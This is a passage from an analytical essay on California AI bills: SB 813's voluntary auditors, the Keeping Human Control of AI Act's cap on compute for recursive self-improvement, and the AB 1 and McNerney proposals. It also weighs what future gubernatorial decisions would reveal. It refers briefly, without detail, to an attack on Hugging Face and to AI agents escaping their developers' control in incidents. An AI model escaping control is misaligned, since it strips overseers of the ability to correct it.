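By the summer of 2026 that bargain was gone, and the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Technology trade associations opposed it, while AI safety groups supported it. The legislature then dropped the commission and both sets of standards. The Senate had passed an earlier version with a commission by 31 to 7, and it approved the final text 37 to 0.

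Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations," which are auditors the state recognizes as experts in AI risk. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, a completed audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

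*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, presented the law as carrying out one of the Working Group's main recommendations. The law does so only in part, because its system is voluntary. That makes it least useful against a company with something to hide, which can decline to hire an auditor.

SB 813 doesn't show whether Newsom would have accepted compulsory audits after the attack on Hugging Face, because the legislature never sent him a bill that required them. The amendments didn't all favor the industry, since developers lost the legal protection in the original bill. The law is better evidence of what could pass without serious opposition. It may also weaken one practical objection to compulsory audits, that too few qualified auditors exist, by giving firms a reason to enter the business before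 anyone has to hire them.

### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

The legislators who wrote the three state laws didn't think those laws had solved the problem. On 4 September 2026 Wiener, Bores and Didech asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification, because progress was likely to outpace government action (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that California legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. In November Singer and colleagues listed problems California still had to address, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors and each generation speeds up work on the next.

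The new legislative session opened on 7 December 2026, and Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act that day. Attorney General Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor it. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) described the bill's central idea as "speed limits" for AI.

Large developers would report monthly how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would then cap the share of computing power a company could devote to recursive self-improvement and require a wait before the company used a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing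 Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but he didn't name them.

The office could also require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on reducing risks. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before taking any such step. Accounts of the bill differ on whether some limits would apply from the start or only after those findings.

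Because the bill would cap the share of computing power used for self-improvement rather than the amount, a laboratory that doubled its total computing power could double its work on self-improvement without breaking the law. It would also be hard to decide what counts as self-improvement, because AI already writes much of the code at the leading laboratories. Even so, the bill goes further than SB 1047, which could have delayed a dangerous model but would not have limited how much computing power a developer used.

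The bill can distinguish between explanations that fit both of Newsom's decisions, because it is very different from its predecessors and the next governor will decide on it if it passes.

| If this was the main obstacle in 2024 | What to expect for Becker's bill |
|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Legislators and the governor take it more seriously than SB 1047, because of the attack on Hugging Face and the 79 other incidents OpenAI has acknowledged |
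| Costs to start-ups or harm to open models | Little opposition on these grounds, since it covers five laboratories and limits their own use of computing power |
| Federal jurisdiction | A veto whatever the text says, as long as it is a state law |
| Competition with China | Strong opposition, since it would directly slow American laboratories |
| Lobbying by the largest companies | A veto, or amendments until those companies can accept it |
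| Newsom's own ties and ambitions | A better chance, if his successor is less close to the industry |

A governor worried about thin evidence and one worried about opposition from large companies would both have vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. They should now disagree about a binding limit, because the evidence that AI agents can escape their developers' control is much stronger, but a limit would burden the largest companies more than either earlier bill. If the next governor says the risk is real and still refuses any binding limit, thin evidence would be a poor explanation for the resistance. Lobbying would be a poor explanation if the governor accepts a limit that the five companies fight to the end.

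A new governor will also help test the personal explanations. If someone with different friends and donors vetoes Becker's bill for the reasons Newsom gave, Newsom's ties to the industry will look less important.

Several things have again changed at once, so Becker's bill by itself would leave many of the same combinations of explanations open. A veto might only mean that the cap was too strict, or that the governor sincerely thought the cap would help China. A signature could reflect the incident, the new governor or the companies' own change of mind.

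Legislators introduced other bills on the same day, which offer more evidence. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 without capping computing power. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, require risk assessments before internal use as well as release, and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. Developers would have 24 hours to report incidents, including losses of control like those of the past summer, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research. That definition would cover a rich laboratory with few customers, which SB 53's revenue threshold misses.

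McNerney went further than Becker by proposing a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. Another of his bills would require continuous oversight by outside evaluators established under earlier legislation, apparently SB 813 (Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026)). His package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

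If several of these bills reach the governor in the same year, the president, the evidence and the state of Chinese AI will be the same for all of them, and only the texts and the opposition will differ. If the governor signed AB 1 but vetoed the cap on computing power, that would show that outside evaluators and emergency powers were acceptable and the cap was not. Newsom's decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53 don't allow this comparison because they came a year apart. The bills may still merge or die in committee, in which case the most useful evidence will be the amendments and who asked for them.
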